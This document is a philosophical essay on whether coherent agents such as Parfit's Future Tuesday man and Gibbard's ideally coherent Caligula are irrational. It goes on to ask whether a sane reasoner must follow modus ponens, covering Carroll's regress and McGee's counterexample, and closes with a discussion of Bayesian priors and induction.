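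Korsgaard hoped to derive morality from requirements like this one. Street thinks they have far too little content for that, and that the content of our reasons comes from whatever we happen to value. On Walden's account, both sides recognise two possible sources of correct answers about what to do: practical reason as such and a person's contingent starting points. If neither gives you any concern for your pain next Tuesday, or for other people's suffering, the Humean sees no ground for saying you have a reason to avoid that pain or relieve that suffering.

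Unlike Smith's 1994 theory, Street's doesn't require rational agents to converge. Hubin's example of two people, one who wants others to flourish and one who wants them to suffer, is compatible with her theory, since each can have reasons the other lacks. The harder cases for her are people whose attitudes seem to fit together perfectly but whose values seem insane.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit's man with Future Tuesday Indifference cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows how much worse it will be and that he will feel it himself. He doesn't think that Tuesdays are holy or that pain is good for you on them, and he knows that Tuesday differs from other days only in name.

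Parfit thought this man plainly irrational. If he is, rationality requires more than true beliefs and coherent desires, because he seems to have both. Adams (1989) finds Parfit persuasive in arguing that an ultimate aim, one pursued for its own sake, can be irrational, but less helpful in finding general criteria for which aims are. The man has at least two faults that might explain why we find him irrational. He draws an arbitrary line between Tuesday and the rest of the week, and he is indifferent to something awful.

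Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) asks us to imagine the man in more detail before we condemn him. We might suppose that his attitude changes at midnight, so that on Tuesday he minds the agony as much as anyone would and bitterly regrets having chosen it. His earlier self has then plotted against his Tuesday self, who will try to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. This may well horrify us, but we could be reacting to what one agent does to another, or to the conflict between them, rather than to a defect in what the man values on Monday.

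On a theory that bases reasons on desires, he might still be at fault on Monday, because under Sobel's principle about future reasons he should choose Wednesday. But Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, counts Street among those who think that only present attitudes give people reasons, and criticises Sobel's defence of the principle as circular. Sobel says that people who follow the principle serve their own concerns, but the two sides disagree about whether a person's future concerns are among those they should serve now.

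Shemmer also thinks the principle demands too much. Suppose a scholar will one day lose all her intellectual interests and live for money. She doesn't think such a life is wrong, but she can't see its attraction. The principle implies that she must start working towards her future fortune now, which seems odd. Shemmer proposes that future reasons sometimes have authority in the present, partly because we are often wrong about what we care about now, which gives us reason to adopt stable policies towards the future. This may apply to a reckless hiker who says he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair, but it seems less likely to apply to Parfit's man, who isn't confused about what he cares about.

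Street's other version of the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. He notices the sensation of the surgeon's cutting but stays calm, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of walking on hot coals. It is no longer obvious that he suffers, or that he was foolish to choose the Tuesday operation. Street argues that a man whose indifference was coherent would be very unlike us. When we call him irrational, we are probably picturing an ordinary person who doesn't care about Tuesday pain in advance but will suffer from it when Tuesday comes.

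### Chappell's experience machine

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell replies that Street's calm man, whom Chappell calls Indy, isn't the man we were supposed to judge. Some quirk of Indy's constitution detaches him from pain at regular intervals, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. He may simply prefer to have pains when they don't make him suffer, which is perfectly sensible and needn't involve any preference about Tuesdays.

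Chappell instead imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and who is indifferent to Tuesday pain because it is on a Tuesday. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, his pain feels as bad as ever. Chappell then gives him a choice between two uses of a machine that can produce any experience. It can give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or it can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays has to choose the intense suffering.

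Chappell thinks either answer from Indy will be awkward for Street. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane but was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good reply to Street's claim about our intuitions. The man's suffering on the machine would be just like ours, so we can't excuse his choice by supposing he won't suffer much. Street could say that the man will want the pain to stop only because he has a false belief about the date, and that a wish based on a false belief has no special authority. But it is hard to believe that learning the correct date could show him he had nothing to complain about.

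Street can still deny that the man has made a mistake. Chappell shows that we still find him irrational after removing two sources of confusion, but Street's theory implies that his choice is right for him if his attitudes entail it. The intuition counts against her theory without refuting it. A reader who had assumed the Buddhist version told Chappell that the man did seem irrational in the new one, but added that this judgment involved mentally filling in details the story left open. That is a reason to be cautious in judging a creature nobody has met, though it is hard to think of a detail that would make the choice sensible and still leave the man as Chappell describes him.

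### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula has a single ultimate aim, which is that other people suffer as much as possible. He knows the facts, chooses effective means, and has no independent desires that his cruelty could frustrate. The Roman emperor presumably wanted other things for their own sake, but Gibbard's Caligula wants them only if they help him hurt people. This makes him more like Clippy, the hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, except that his goal is suffering.

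The man who torments his dog is an easier case for Street than Caligula. He may love his sister, hate bullies and remember being fond of a dog as a boy. If he thought these attitudes through, they might commit him to stopping. Caligula's attitudes could not commit him to stopping, however long he thought about them.

Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing it. Our own values still give us excellent reasons to lock him up, and Street and Parfit could agree about how closely to guard him. But Street has to accept that our reasons not to be cruel depend on values we might not have had. For Yudkowsky, cruelty would still be wrong if everyone came to enjoy it. On Street's theory, if we all turned into coherent Caligulas, we would have reason to torture each other. We can only say that our present values give us reason to prevent that change.

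Street can make this easier to accept by distinguishing moral reasons from reasons overall. *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a post by the blogger exapologist, recommends her constructivism, and a commenter there, Angra Mainyu, reports how Street handles Caligula. Street apparently asks us to put aside our linguistic intuitions about what counts as a strictly moral reason, which may not match what someone has most reason to do. We could then call Caligula immoral without implying that he has any reason to stop.

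Angra Mainyu saw a possible consequence of this view. Caligula plausibly isn't morally good, whatever anybody's attitudes are. If so, a constructivist could say that there are moral facts independent of all our attitudes, but no such facts about reasons. A sane reasoner might then discover a mind-independent moral fact and have no reason to take it into account.

The blogger prefers a version that ties reasons to the species. Natural selection gave human beings certain basic evaluative judgements, and these give members of our species reasons that don't depend on each person's passing desires. The explanation for why we have these judgements and not others is "that's just how we're made". This version would give most people a reason not to be cruel. It would be harder to defend if a coherent Caligula were born to human parents, because its defenders would have to explain why other people's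 judgements determined his reasons.

Katzke reports Parfit's 2017 argument that constructivism like Street's leads to nihilism, because nothing matters if no reasons are independent of our attitudes. Street's contribution to the same exchange is titled *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters* (2017). On her theory, things can still matter to people, and she sees no need for them to matter in Parfit's sense as well. That does little to satisfy a realist, who wants to say that the agony of Caligula's victims matters even though it doesn't matter to Caligula.

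### What an expressivist and a realist say about him

Gibbard agrees that Caligula is coherent but doesn't conclude that he has reason to torture people. For Gibbard, judging that Caligula ought to stop means planning to stop if you were in his position, with his desires. Planning to stop doesn't mean predicting that you would. A man who knows he always wants to drive home when drunk can plan to give his keys to the barman. Similarly, you can plan not to torture anyone even if torturing people became the only thing you wanted to do, and if you have this plan, you can sincerely say that Caligula is mistaken about what to do.

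According to *On Thinking How to Live* (2006), a review of Gibbard's book, Gibbard first describes imaginary creatures who think and plan, then argues that expressivism is true of their thoughts about what to do, and finally suggests that we are such creatures. If he is right about us, "Caligula has reason to torture people" expresses a plan to torture people if one were Caligula. Street presumably has no such plan. She means only to say what Caligula's attitudes entail, so she and Gibbard could seem to contradict each other while agreeing about everything in Caligula's mind.

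An expressivist has to accept that Caligula will call us mistaken as sincerely as we call him mistaken, because he also has plans for what to do if he were one of us, and they involve extensive torture. Gibbard can add that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because most of us plan to avoid it in that situation too. But this claim also expresses a plan that Caligula doesn't share.

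Gibbard says his theory gives realists more than this suggests. Schroeter and Schroeter report in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* that he claims to have bridged the gap between expressivism and realism by using only expressivist materials to show that normative terms signify a natural property. But for Gibbard, deciding which property they signify is still part of deciding how to live, and Caligula would choose a different one.

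Another difficulty concerns self-doubt. Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* discusses Daskal's objection that Gibbard can't make sense of "innocent mistakes of mental constitution", which come from deficient underlying preferences and not from poor planning. Caligula's mistake, if he makes one, is in his underlying preferences, which we can easily criticise by consulting our own plans. But a woman who wonders whether her own deepest preferences are as bad as Caligula's will probably conclude, if she consults her plans, that her preferences are fine, and Caligula would conclude the same about his preferences from his own plans.

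A realist can explain her worry by saying that there is a fact about what is worth wanting and that she may have it wrong. The realist also says that the agony of Caligula's victims gives him a decisive reason to stop, and that he fails to respond to it. Most people would want to say the same. But the realist must accept that nothing in Caligula's own attitudes supports the charge, and that he could sincerely deny it after hearing every argument.

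The Tuesday case is also of limited use against Caligula. If Parfit's man is irrational because he draws an arbitrary line, Caligula may escape the same charge, since he wants everyone else to suffer every day. He treats himself differently from others, but so do most people, and a realist would hardly be satisfied if he became consistent by torturing himself too. To call both men irrational, the realist has to say that each fails to respond to how bad agony is. Someone could agree with Parfit that indifference to agony on Tuesdays is irrational because it is arbitrary, and still think that Caligula is perfectly rational.

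### Worsnip's middle position

Some Kantians try to fault Caligula on less controversial grounds by showing that he is incoherent after all. Worsnip examines Julia Markovits's argument in *Moral Reason* (2014) that it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more fundamental end it serves. On her view, if you value flossing, you must value healthy teeth, and therefore freedom from pain or a longer life. You must then value yourself, and finally humanity. Since an agent has to value something, every coherent agent would have to value humanity.

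Worsnip replies that we should be able to recognise incoherence without first deciding what there is good reason to value. If someone thinks that all taxes are illegitimate but that sales taxes are fine, a socialist and a libertarian can agree that these beliefs clash. By contrast, valuing flossing without caring about your teeth looks silly only because we can't think of another good reason to floss. Someone who valued flossing for its own sake would be eccentric but coherent. Similarly, Caligula can value his instruments of torture as means to suffering, and value suffering for its own sake, without being committed to valuing humanity.

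Worsnip doesn't think Caligula's coherence clears him of irrationality, because someone whose attitudes fit together can still be substantively irrational. A realist can therefore accept Gibbard's description of Caligula in full, including the coherence, and still call him irrational. Worsnip thinks Foot and Williams, who seemed to have shown otherwise, confused incoherence with substantive irrationality. Williams said it was "bluff" to call a cruel man irrational just because cruelty didn't put him off. That is right if "irrational" means incoherent. But if the man had a reason to stop, that would imply only that he was substantively irrational to carry on, and Williams hadn't shown that he wasn't.

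The distinction also explains why coherence can seem to support cruelty. Suppose Caligula intends to kill someone in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. He would be incoherent if he didn't intend to use one. On Street's theory, his attitudes may well give him a reason to use the cleaver. Worsnip thinks coherence forbids only the combination of intending such a killing, believing the cleaver is necessary and not intending to use it. Caligula could also restore coherence by giving up the murder, and that is what his reasons support.

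Worsnip uses an example to challenge the explanation that Caligula seems rational because he has no desire that morality would serve. Ben badly wants to avoid doing wrong and knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, but he believes without justification that this suffering isn't morally important. Suppose that eating meat is wrong. Ben's desire to avoid doing wrong then gives him a reason to stop, even on a view like Foot's or Williams's, yet there is still a sense in which he isn't irrational to eat a steak, because his attitudes fit together. If coherence explains our reaction to Ben, it can also explain our reaction to Caligula, and we don't have to suppose that Caligula lacks reasons to be moral.

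Worsnip compares people like this to a man who believes the Earth is flat. The man knows what scientists say but thinks they are all part of a conspiracy. His beliefs may be coherent, but most of us would still call him irrational because he doesn't respond to the evidence. Errol Lord (2018) would excuse people who ignore moral reasons if they have no disposition to act on those reasons. Worsnip answers that this would excuse the flat-earther too, since the man has no disposition to believe scientists.

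Benjamin Kiesewetter (2017) proposes that an attitude is irrational only if no possible evidence could give someone good reason to have it. Under this test, Parfit's man counts as irrational but most immoral people don't, since in some possible circumstances there would be good reason to do what they intend. Worsnip points out that someone who intends to start a nuclear war in our world wouldn't count as irrational either, because in some other possible world a nuclear war would do more good than harm. He also suspects that anyone who intends to torture babies for fun would count as irrational. Caligula might too, for the same reason, which would be an odd result for a theory meant to separate immorality from irrationality.

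Street can accept the distinction between the two kinds of rationality. She can agree that a substantively rational person responds to the reasons they have, and say that Caligula does this, because his reasons come from his attitudes and he acts on them. The comparison with the flat-earther won't persuade her, because although she can agree that the flat-earther ignores evidence about the shape of the Earth, she denies that there is anything independent of Caligula's attitudes for him to ignore in the same way.

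Worsnip thinks the burden of proof is on people who accept that there are moral requirements but deny that they always give reasons. That counts somewhat against the view that Angra Mainyu describes, on which Caligula's cruelty is wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes but he may have no reason to avoid it. It counts less against a constructivist who says that moral requirements, like reasons, depend on attitudes. Worsnip doesn't claim to have proved that immoral people always have reasons to behave better.

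Street, Gibbard and Worsnip can all accept that Caligula is coherent, that he knows his victims are in agony, and that being coherent won't make him stop. They disagree about whether the victims' agony is a reason for him to stop when nothing he cares about makes it one, and more information about Caligula wouldn't settle their disagreement.

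## Whether a sane reasoner must follow modus ponens

Anyone who calls Caligula coherent assumes that he can reason. For example, if he believes that "if the cleaver isn't in the armoury, it's in the kitchen", and finds that it isn't in the armoury, he will look in the kitchen. He is using modus ponens, the rule that from "if A then B" and "A" one may infer "B". Following this rule seems a minimal requirement for sanity, but Hallquist's example of a mind without it came from a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, which suggests that nobody could argue such a mind into following it.

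### Carroll's regress

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down some reasoning from Euclid:

A. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.

Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise observes that a reader could resist Z in two ways. One reader might agree that Z follows from A and B but doubt that A and B are true. Another might accept A and B without accepting that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise then plays the second reader and challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z.

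Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant what the second reader doubts:

C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C as soon as it is in the notebook. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z, and the Tortoise asks why. He answers that if all three are true, Z must be true. But this is another "if" statement, and someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. So Achilles adds it:

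D. If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says logic would now "take you by the throat", and the Tortoise has him write down another step, E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count, he has reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

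Each new line says that Z follows from the lines before it. Once Achilles has written it down, it is one of those lines, and the Tortoise can ask whether Z follows from the longer list. After a thousand steps, the Tortoise has still accepted some premises and not drawn the conclusion. Nor was a premise missing at the start. If Z follows from A and B, it follows without any help from C. (Strictly, the first step isn't modus ponens, because neither A nor B contains an "if", but the step from A, B and C to Z is.)

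A rule of inference is something a reasoner does with premises, so adding the rule as another premise doesn't make the reasoner follow it. An argument couldn't give modus ponens to a mind that followed no rules, because the mind would have to infer something to get from the premises to the conclusion. A mind with other rules might be argued into adopting modus ponens, but it must have acquired its first rule in some other way, perhaps by training or by being built with it.

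Carroll didn't say explicitly what his dialogue was meant to show. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody responded to the dialogue in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before.

### Asserting, inferring and being justified

A test of sanity could require a mind to assert modus ponens, to be disposed to infer by it, or to be justified in doing so. The Tortoise would pass the first test, because it accepts every statement of the rule that Achilles can write, but fail the second, because it doesn't draw the conclusion. A child who has never heard of the rule would fail the first test but pass the second. If you tell her that she has swimming if it's Saturday, and that it is Saturday, she will fetch her towel.

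People who know the rule must also, at some point, just follow it. Broome (2012) argues that following a rule can't always depend on believing that you should follow it. Applying that belief to a particular case would take more reasoning, which would require another such belief, and you would face the same regress as Achilles.

It is harder to say what justifies someone in using the rule. In *Blind Reasoning*, his symposium with Timothy Williamson, Paul Boghossian considers two simple answers and rejects both. One is that the inference only has to be valid. But a valid inference can be unjustified. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* never equals *zⁿ* if *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolboy who jumped to this conclusion about some large numbers, without checking them or knowing of the proof, would have no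 justification for his inference.

The other answer is that the reasoner must be able to know, just by reflecting, that her premises support her conclusion. Perhaps she knows that all inferences by modus ponens are valid. To apply this to a particular inference, she has to reason that it is by modus ponens and therefore valid. But this is the kind of reasoning she was supposed to be justifying. Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind but blameless", meaning we are justified in making them even though we can't first give a reason to trust them.

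### Whether understanding "if" requires the rule

Boghossian proposes that a disposition to infer by modus ponens is part of having the concept "if", which would explain how blind inference could be blameless. You can't be blamed for failing to check the rule before you used it, because until then you couldn't have had any thoughts with "if" in them. On this view, a mind that never infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" doesn't understand "if", even if it produces sentences containing the word, so it isn't rejecting what we believe about conditionals. *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions* points out that the disposition doesn't require an opinion about the rule, so the child with the towel has all she needs to infer blamelessly.

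The proposal needs a restriction, because people can build bad inferences into a concept. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets you infer "A tonk B" from "A", and "B" from "A tonk B". With "tonk" you could infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "grass is green". "Boche", an abusive word for Germans, comes with an inference from being German to being cruel. Boghossian thinks nobody could have the concept "tonk", but he accepts that racists have the concept "boche". He therefore says that an inference built into a concept is justified only if the concept isn't defective.

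Boghossian thinks a concept is defective if it unnecessarily prevents people from asking whether anything falls under it. Physicists can understand "neutrino" and still doubt that neutrinos exist, because they need to accept only that *if* anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. We can't make our acceptance of "if" conditional in the same way, because we would need "if" to state the condition. So he thinks we can't be blamed for using "if" without such a condition.

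That may excuse us, but it is less clear that it justifies us, because having no alternative to a rule doesn't make the rule reliable. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that facts about meaning or concepts can't fundamentally explain why we are justified in using modus ponens. In *Debating the A Priori* (2020), his book with Williamson, Boghossian himself reports a "substantial change of mind". He now thinks that an account of how beliefs can be justified without experience must appeal to intuitions, which he describes as states in which something simply seems true. But he still defends the link between understanding a word and being disposed to make certain inferences.

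### Experts who understand and dissent

Williamson denies any such link. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a course handout on his work, describes two of his examples, Peter and Stephen, who both reject the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks "every F is a G" is true only if there are some Fs, and he believes a conspiracy theory on which foxes don't exist. Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which borderline vixens make the sentence neither true nor false. Their views are odd, but both men mean to use "every" as other English speakers do and may have published articles defending their views about the word, so it would be strange to offer them a language lesson.

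In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) answers that such experts may still have the disposition but not act on it because of their theories. He imagines Vanna, who stops inferring "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" because she thinks inferences of this form fail in quantum mechanics. She is not a counterexample if the inference still strikes her as compelling when she considers it on its own.

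Williamson replies that Vanna could gradually lose even that feeling and still talk fluently with people who have it. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he compares her to a beginner in mathematics who in time stops being tempted by a certain mistake. Boghossian doubts that she would then mean what we mean by "and". An intelligent person can use a familiar word for a different concept, as Einstein did with "simultaneous" in his theory of relativity. Boghossian says that if we don't think Vanna understands "and" because of her expertise, we should be able to imagine a child who learns the word perfectly well without ever finding the inference plausible.

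Paolo Casalegno offered a simpler example of a woman whose disability prevents her from inferring anything. She can still look at a table and correctly report, "The box is red and the book is blue", so she seems to understand "and". But Boghossian points out that it is hard to think of a scene she could describe to show that she understood "if".

Williamson's examples are strong evidence that there is no rule a speaker must accept in every case, but weaker evidence that someone could understand "if" while never using modus ponens. This is because Peter and Stephen reject only one sentence and otherwise reason much as we do. The real expert Williamson cites rejects modus ponens, but also otherwise reasons much as we do.

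### McGee's election

That person is the logician Vann McGee. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, asks us to recall the American presidential election of 1980. Just before it, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe the first two of these statements but not the third:

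1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

The third follows from the others by modus ponens. But if Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter.

In an invented example, Reagan has a 70 per cent chance of winning, Carter 29 per cent and Anderson 1 per cent. The first statement is certain, since Anderson is the only other Republican, and the second has a probability of 71 per cent. The third has a probability of only about 3 per cent, because Anderson has 1 chance in 30 if Reagan loses. The third statement remains improbable even with greater confidence in Reagan. If he has a 99 per cent chance, Carter 0.9 per cent and Anderson 0.1 per cent, the second statement rises to 99.1 per cent, but the third is still only 10 per cent.

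This can't happen when B is a statement without an "if" in it. Ernest Adams proposed that "if A then B" is as acceptable as B is probable given A, written *P(B|A)*. The probability of B is at least *P(A)* × *P(B|A)*, so if A is 71 per cent likely and the conditional is certain, B is at least 71 per cent likely. In McGee's example B is itself a conditional, and to assess it we have to suppose that Reagan loses, which removes nearly all our reason for expecting a Republican to win.

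In another of McGee's examples, you see what looks like a large fish in a distant net. You believe that it is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it's a lungfish. But you don't believe that if it has lungs, it's a lungfish, because an animal that size with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise. McGee concludes that modus ponens fails for some conditionals that contain other conditionals, though he sees every reason to think it "unexceptionable" for simple ones.

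### Replies to McGee

Some logicians read "if A then B" as the material conditional, which is true whenever A is false or B is true. On this reading, the third statement means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is as likely as the second statement, so the example doesn't refute modus ponens. McGee replies that this isn't what "if" means in English. People who were sure that Reagan would win didn't agree that if he lost, Anderson would win.

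He also shows that it is difficult to keep modus ponens without accepting the material conditional. Many people find it obvious that "if A and B, then C" entails "if A, then if B then C", a principle that logicians call exportation. Adapted to the election, his proof runs like this:

1. If Reagan or Anderson wins, and Reagan doesn't, then Anderson does.
2. By exportation, if Reagan or Anderson wins, then if Reagan doesn't, Anderson does.
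3. Reagan will win, so Reagan or Anderson will win.
4. By modus ponens, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

You could put anyone's name in place of Anderson's. To avoid the conclusion, you have to restrict modus ponens or give up exportation, as Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals does.

*Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (Lo Guercio and Rubin, 2024) describes several other replies. E. J. Lowe thinks that the "if" inside the first premise is material and the one in the conclusion isn't, so the argument isn't modus ponens. Roy Sorensen thinks the conclusion may be true but inappropriate to assert. Justin Bledin holds that any information that includes the premises also includes the conclusion, although a person can be justified in believing the premises and not the conclusion. Bledin's view fits the example well. Someone who had ruled out Carter would have to say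 that if it isn't Reagan, it's Anderson, but readers of the polls hadn't ruled Carter out.

Lo Guercio and Rubin blame the words "a Republican". In the first premise these words mean some Republican or other, but someone who has seen the polls naturally takes the second premise to be about Reagan. Lo Guercio and Rubin find the argument acceptable if the words mean some Republican or other in both premises. They add that people who say "if Reagan doesn't win" usually suggest that they don't know whether he will, which is odd when they have just said, in effect, that he will. This may explain part of our discomfort. But the conclusion is improbable on the poll figures however we read the premises, and another of McGee's examples, about a man digging for gold and silver, has no phrase like "a Republican".

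*From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* compares a slightly modified version of the case to a lottery. If there are a hundred tickets and one will win, each has a 99 per cent chance of losing. If a high probability is enough for belief, you can rationally believe of each ticket that it will lose. It follows that they will all lose, but you can't rationally believe that. So even someone who thinks modus ponens is valid may have to accept that rational people don't always believe what follows from their beliefs. Williamson thinks McGee's case differs from cases in which each premise is barely probable enough to believe, because people who had seen the polls were confident of both premises together.

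### Who fails the test

McGee is clearly sane. He may be wrong, as most philosophers think, but he understands "if", gives reasons for his exception and uses modus ponens nearly always. His exception also protects him from a bad bet. On the first set of figures, someone who applied the rule mechanically might bet at even odds that Anderson would beat Carter, with the bet off if Reagan won. They would have 1 chance in 30 of winning that bet.

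A sensible test would therefore require only a disposition to use modus ponens with simple conditionals, and leave open how a reasoner treats nested ones. It would exclude the Tortoise and the program that prints 3, whether or not they count as minds. It wouldn't exclude Clippy, which has to work out that if it melts down the hospital it will have more steel, or a Dalek who is good at chess.

The tormentor can also follow modus ponens. Someone might tell him that if an act is cruel, it is wrong, and that what he is doing is cruel. If he accepted both claims, he would have to accept that he is doing wrong or give up one of them. But he doesn't accept the first. Any argument for it would have premises too, and he could follow every step and still reject one of them. He can use modus ponens to draw conclusions from beliefs he already has, but it doesn't give him any moral beliefs to start from.

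A realist might build the missing premise into the word "wrong", as Boghossian builds modus ponens into "if". Anyone who understood "wrong" would then be disposed to infer that a cruel act was wrong. But "boche" shows that an inference can be part of a concept without being justified, and "wrong" doesn't seem indispensable in the way "if" is. An error theorist can understand the word and still ask whether anything is wrong. Boghossian (2021), in *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori*, argues that we can be justified in believing moral principles without relying on experience, but that understanding them can't fully explain this justification. If he is right, a neighbour who knows that the tormentor is doing wrong must rely on something besides her understanding of the word and her ability to infer.

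## Which starting assumptions about evidence a sane reasoner must have

Someone could be good at deductive logic but hopeless at learning from experience. The tormentor expects the dog to yelp when he kicks it, because it has yelped every time before. But "it has always yelped" doesn't entail "it will yelp this time", so he would break no rule of deductive logic if he expected it to wag its tail instead. Most of us would still doubt his sanity, though it is harder to say what rule he would be breaking.

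### Priors and updating

Bayesians, who take their name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, treat degrees of belief as probabilities. These have to obey a few axioms. No probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of A given B is then:

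*P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)*

A reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities she had before taking in the evidence. When she learns B and nothing else, she updates by making her prior probability of A given B her new probability for A.

A prior determines both a reasoner's first guess and how she will learn from evidence. Suppose a machine drops a red or a white ball whenever someone pulls its lever, and nobody knows how it works. As Yudkowsky explains in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, someone who only says "fifty-fifty" about the first ball hasn't given a prior. A prior for ten balls gives a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, and those probabilities determine how she will respond to any balls she sees. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, finds this "a bit alien", because a Bayesian decides how she will interpret the evidence before she sees it.

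### Three reasoners

Lucy, Hal and Mira each give probability 1/2 to the first ball being red. After *r* reds in *n* balls, they give these probabilities to the next one being red:

- Lucy: (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2)
- Hal: 1/2
- Mira: (*n* − *r* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Lucy uses Laplace's law of succession, which follows from treating every possible long-run proportion of reds as equally likely. After three reds in a row, Lucy gives 4/5 to a fourth, Hal gives 1/2 and Mira gives 1/5. After a hundred, Lucy gives 101/102 to another red. Hal still gives 1/2, because nothing he observes changes his estimate, and Mira gives 1/102, because she treats each red as evidence against another.

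Neither of them is incoherent, though. To find the probability that someone gives to a sequence, multiply the probabilities they give to each ball in turn. For red-red-white, Mira's are 1/2, 1/3 and 3/4, which makes 1/8. These are the results for every three-ball sequence that begins with red:

| Sequence | Lucy | Hal | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-red-red | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| red-red-white | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
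| red-white-red | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| red-white-white | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

Each column adds up to 1/2. Swapping the colours gives the four sequences that begin with white, with the same probabilities, so each reasoner's total is 1. The total is also 1 for longer sequences, because Mira's probabilities for red and white add up to 1 at every point.

All three also update correctly. Suppose Mira has seen two reds. Her probability for a third is her probability for red-red-red divided by her probability for starting with two reds. That is 1/24 divided by 1/6, or 1/4, and her rule also gives 1/4. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky says that updating guarantees "a certain kind of consistency, but not correctness", and compares it to having five maps of a city that agree with each other but not with the city.

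Reasoners like Hal and Mira both appear in Yudkowsky's essays. In *Inductive Bias*, he describes a prior that the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "binomial monkey". A monkey tosses ten balls into an urn, choosing red each time with probability 1/4. If you are sure of this and then draw three reds, your probability that the next ball is red is still 1/4, because the monkey chose each ball's color independently. Hal reasons like someone who is sure that the monkey chose red with probability 1/2 each time.

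Mira is one of the minds with "anti-Laplacian" priors in Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. These minds think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Their priors have never worked, but they take that as a reason to expect the priors to work next time. Hallquist borrowed the example for his list of minds that no argument would persuade.

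This is a good answer by Mira's standards, since a long run of failures makes her expect a success. Lucy can point to her own long run of successes, but that will persuade only someone who already reasons as she does. Yudkowsky accepts that his own defence of induction is circular in the same way. He thinks the best anyone can do is use the mind they have to examine how they reason. He adds that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains like Mira's. That is probably true, but Mira would take those failures as evidence that such brains were about to succeed.

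It can also be right to expect an outcome less the more often you have seen it. Suppose you know that an urn held ten red and ten white balls, and you have drawn three reds and six whites without putting any back. Seven of the remaining eleven balls are red, so your probability of drawing a red should be 7/11, not the 4/11 that Lucy's rule would give. Hal's answer would be right for a fair coin. But it seems insane to reason like Mira about a machine you know nothing about, and to keep doing so after a hundred reds.

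### Treating all possibilities alike

Even if someone who knows nothing about the machine should treat all the possibilities equally, there are different ways to divide them up. Hal's prior gives the same probability to every sequence, while Lucy's gives the same probability to every possible number of reds, so for three balls she gives 1/4 each to none, one, two and three reds.

Yudkowsky confused some readers by saying that a reasoner with a "maximum-entropy" prior, roughly the most evenly spread one, never learns anything. In *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias*, a later discussion of the post, one reader objected that the uniform prior does change when you update it. Another suggested that Yudkowsky must mean a prior spread evenly over the sequences of draws, not over the unknown features of the urn. That reader also noticed that the monkey who prefers white doesn't quite fit this description.

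Roger White argued in 2015 that induction does well even if every sequence is equally likely. We can easily invent a sequence on which an inductive reasoner keeps succeeding, but it is very hard to invent one on which she keeps failing, because she stops making predictions when they go wrong. White concluded that the world is more likely to be one where induction succeeds than one where it fails.

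Barnett and Li show in *Fool Me Once* that this doesn't follow. In their scoring, a method gains one point for each correct prediction, loses one for each mistake, and gets nothing when it makes no prediction. However a sequence begins, red comes next in exactly half of its possible continuations. If all sequences are equally likely, every method therefore has an expected score of zero.

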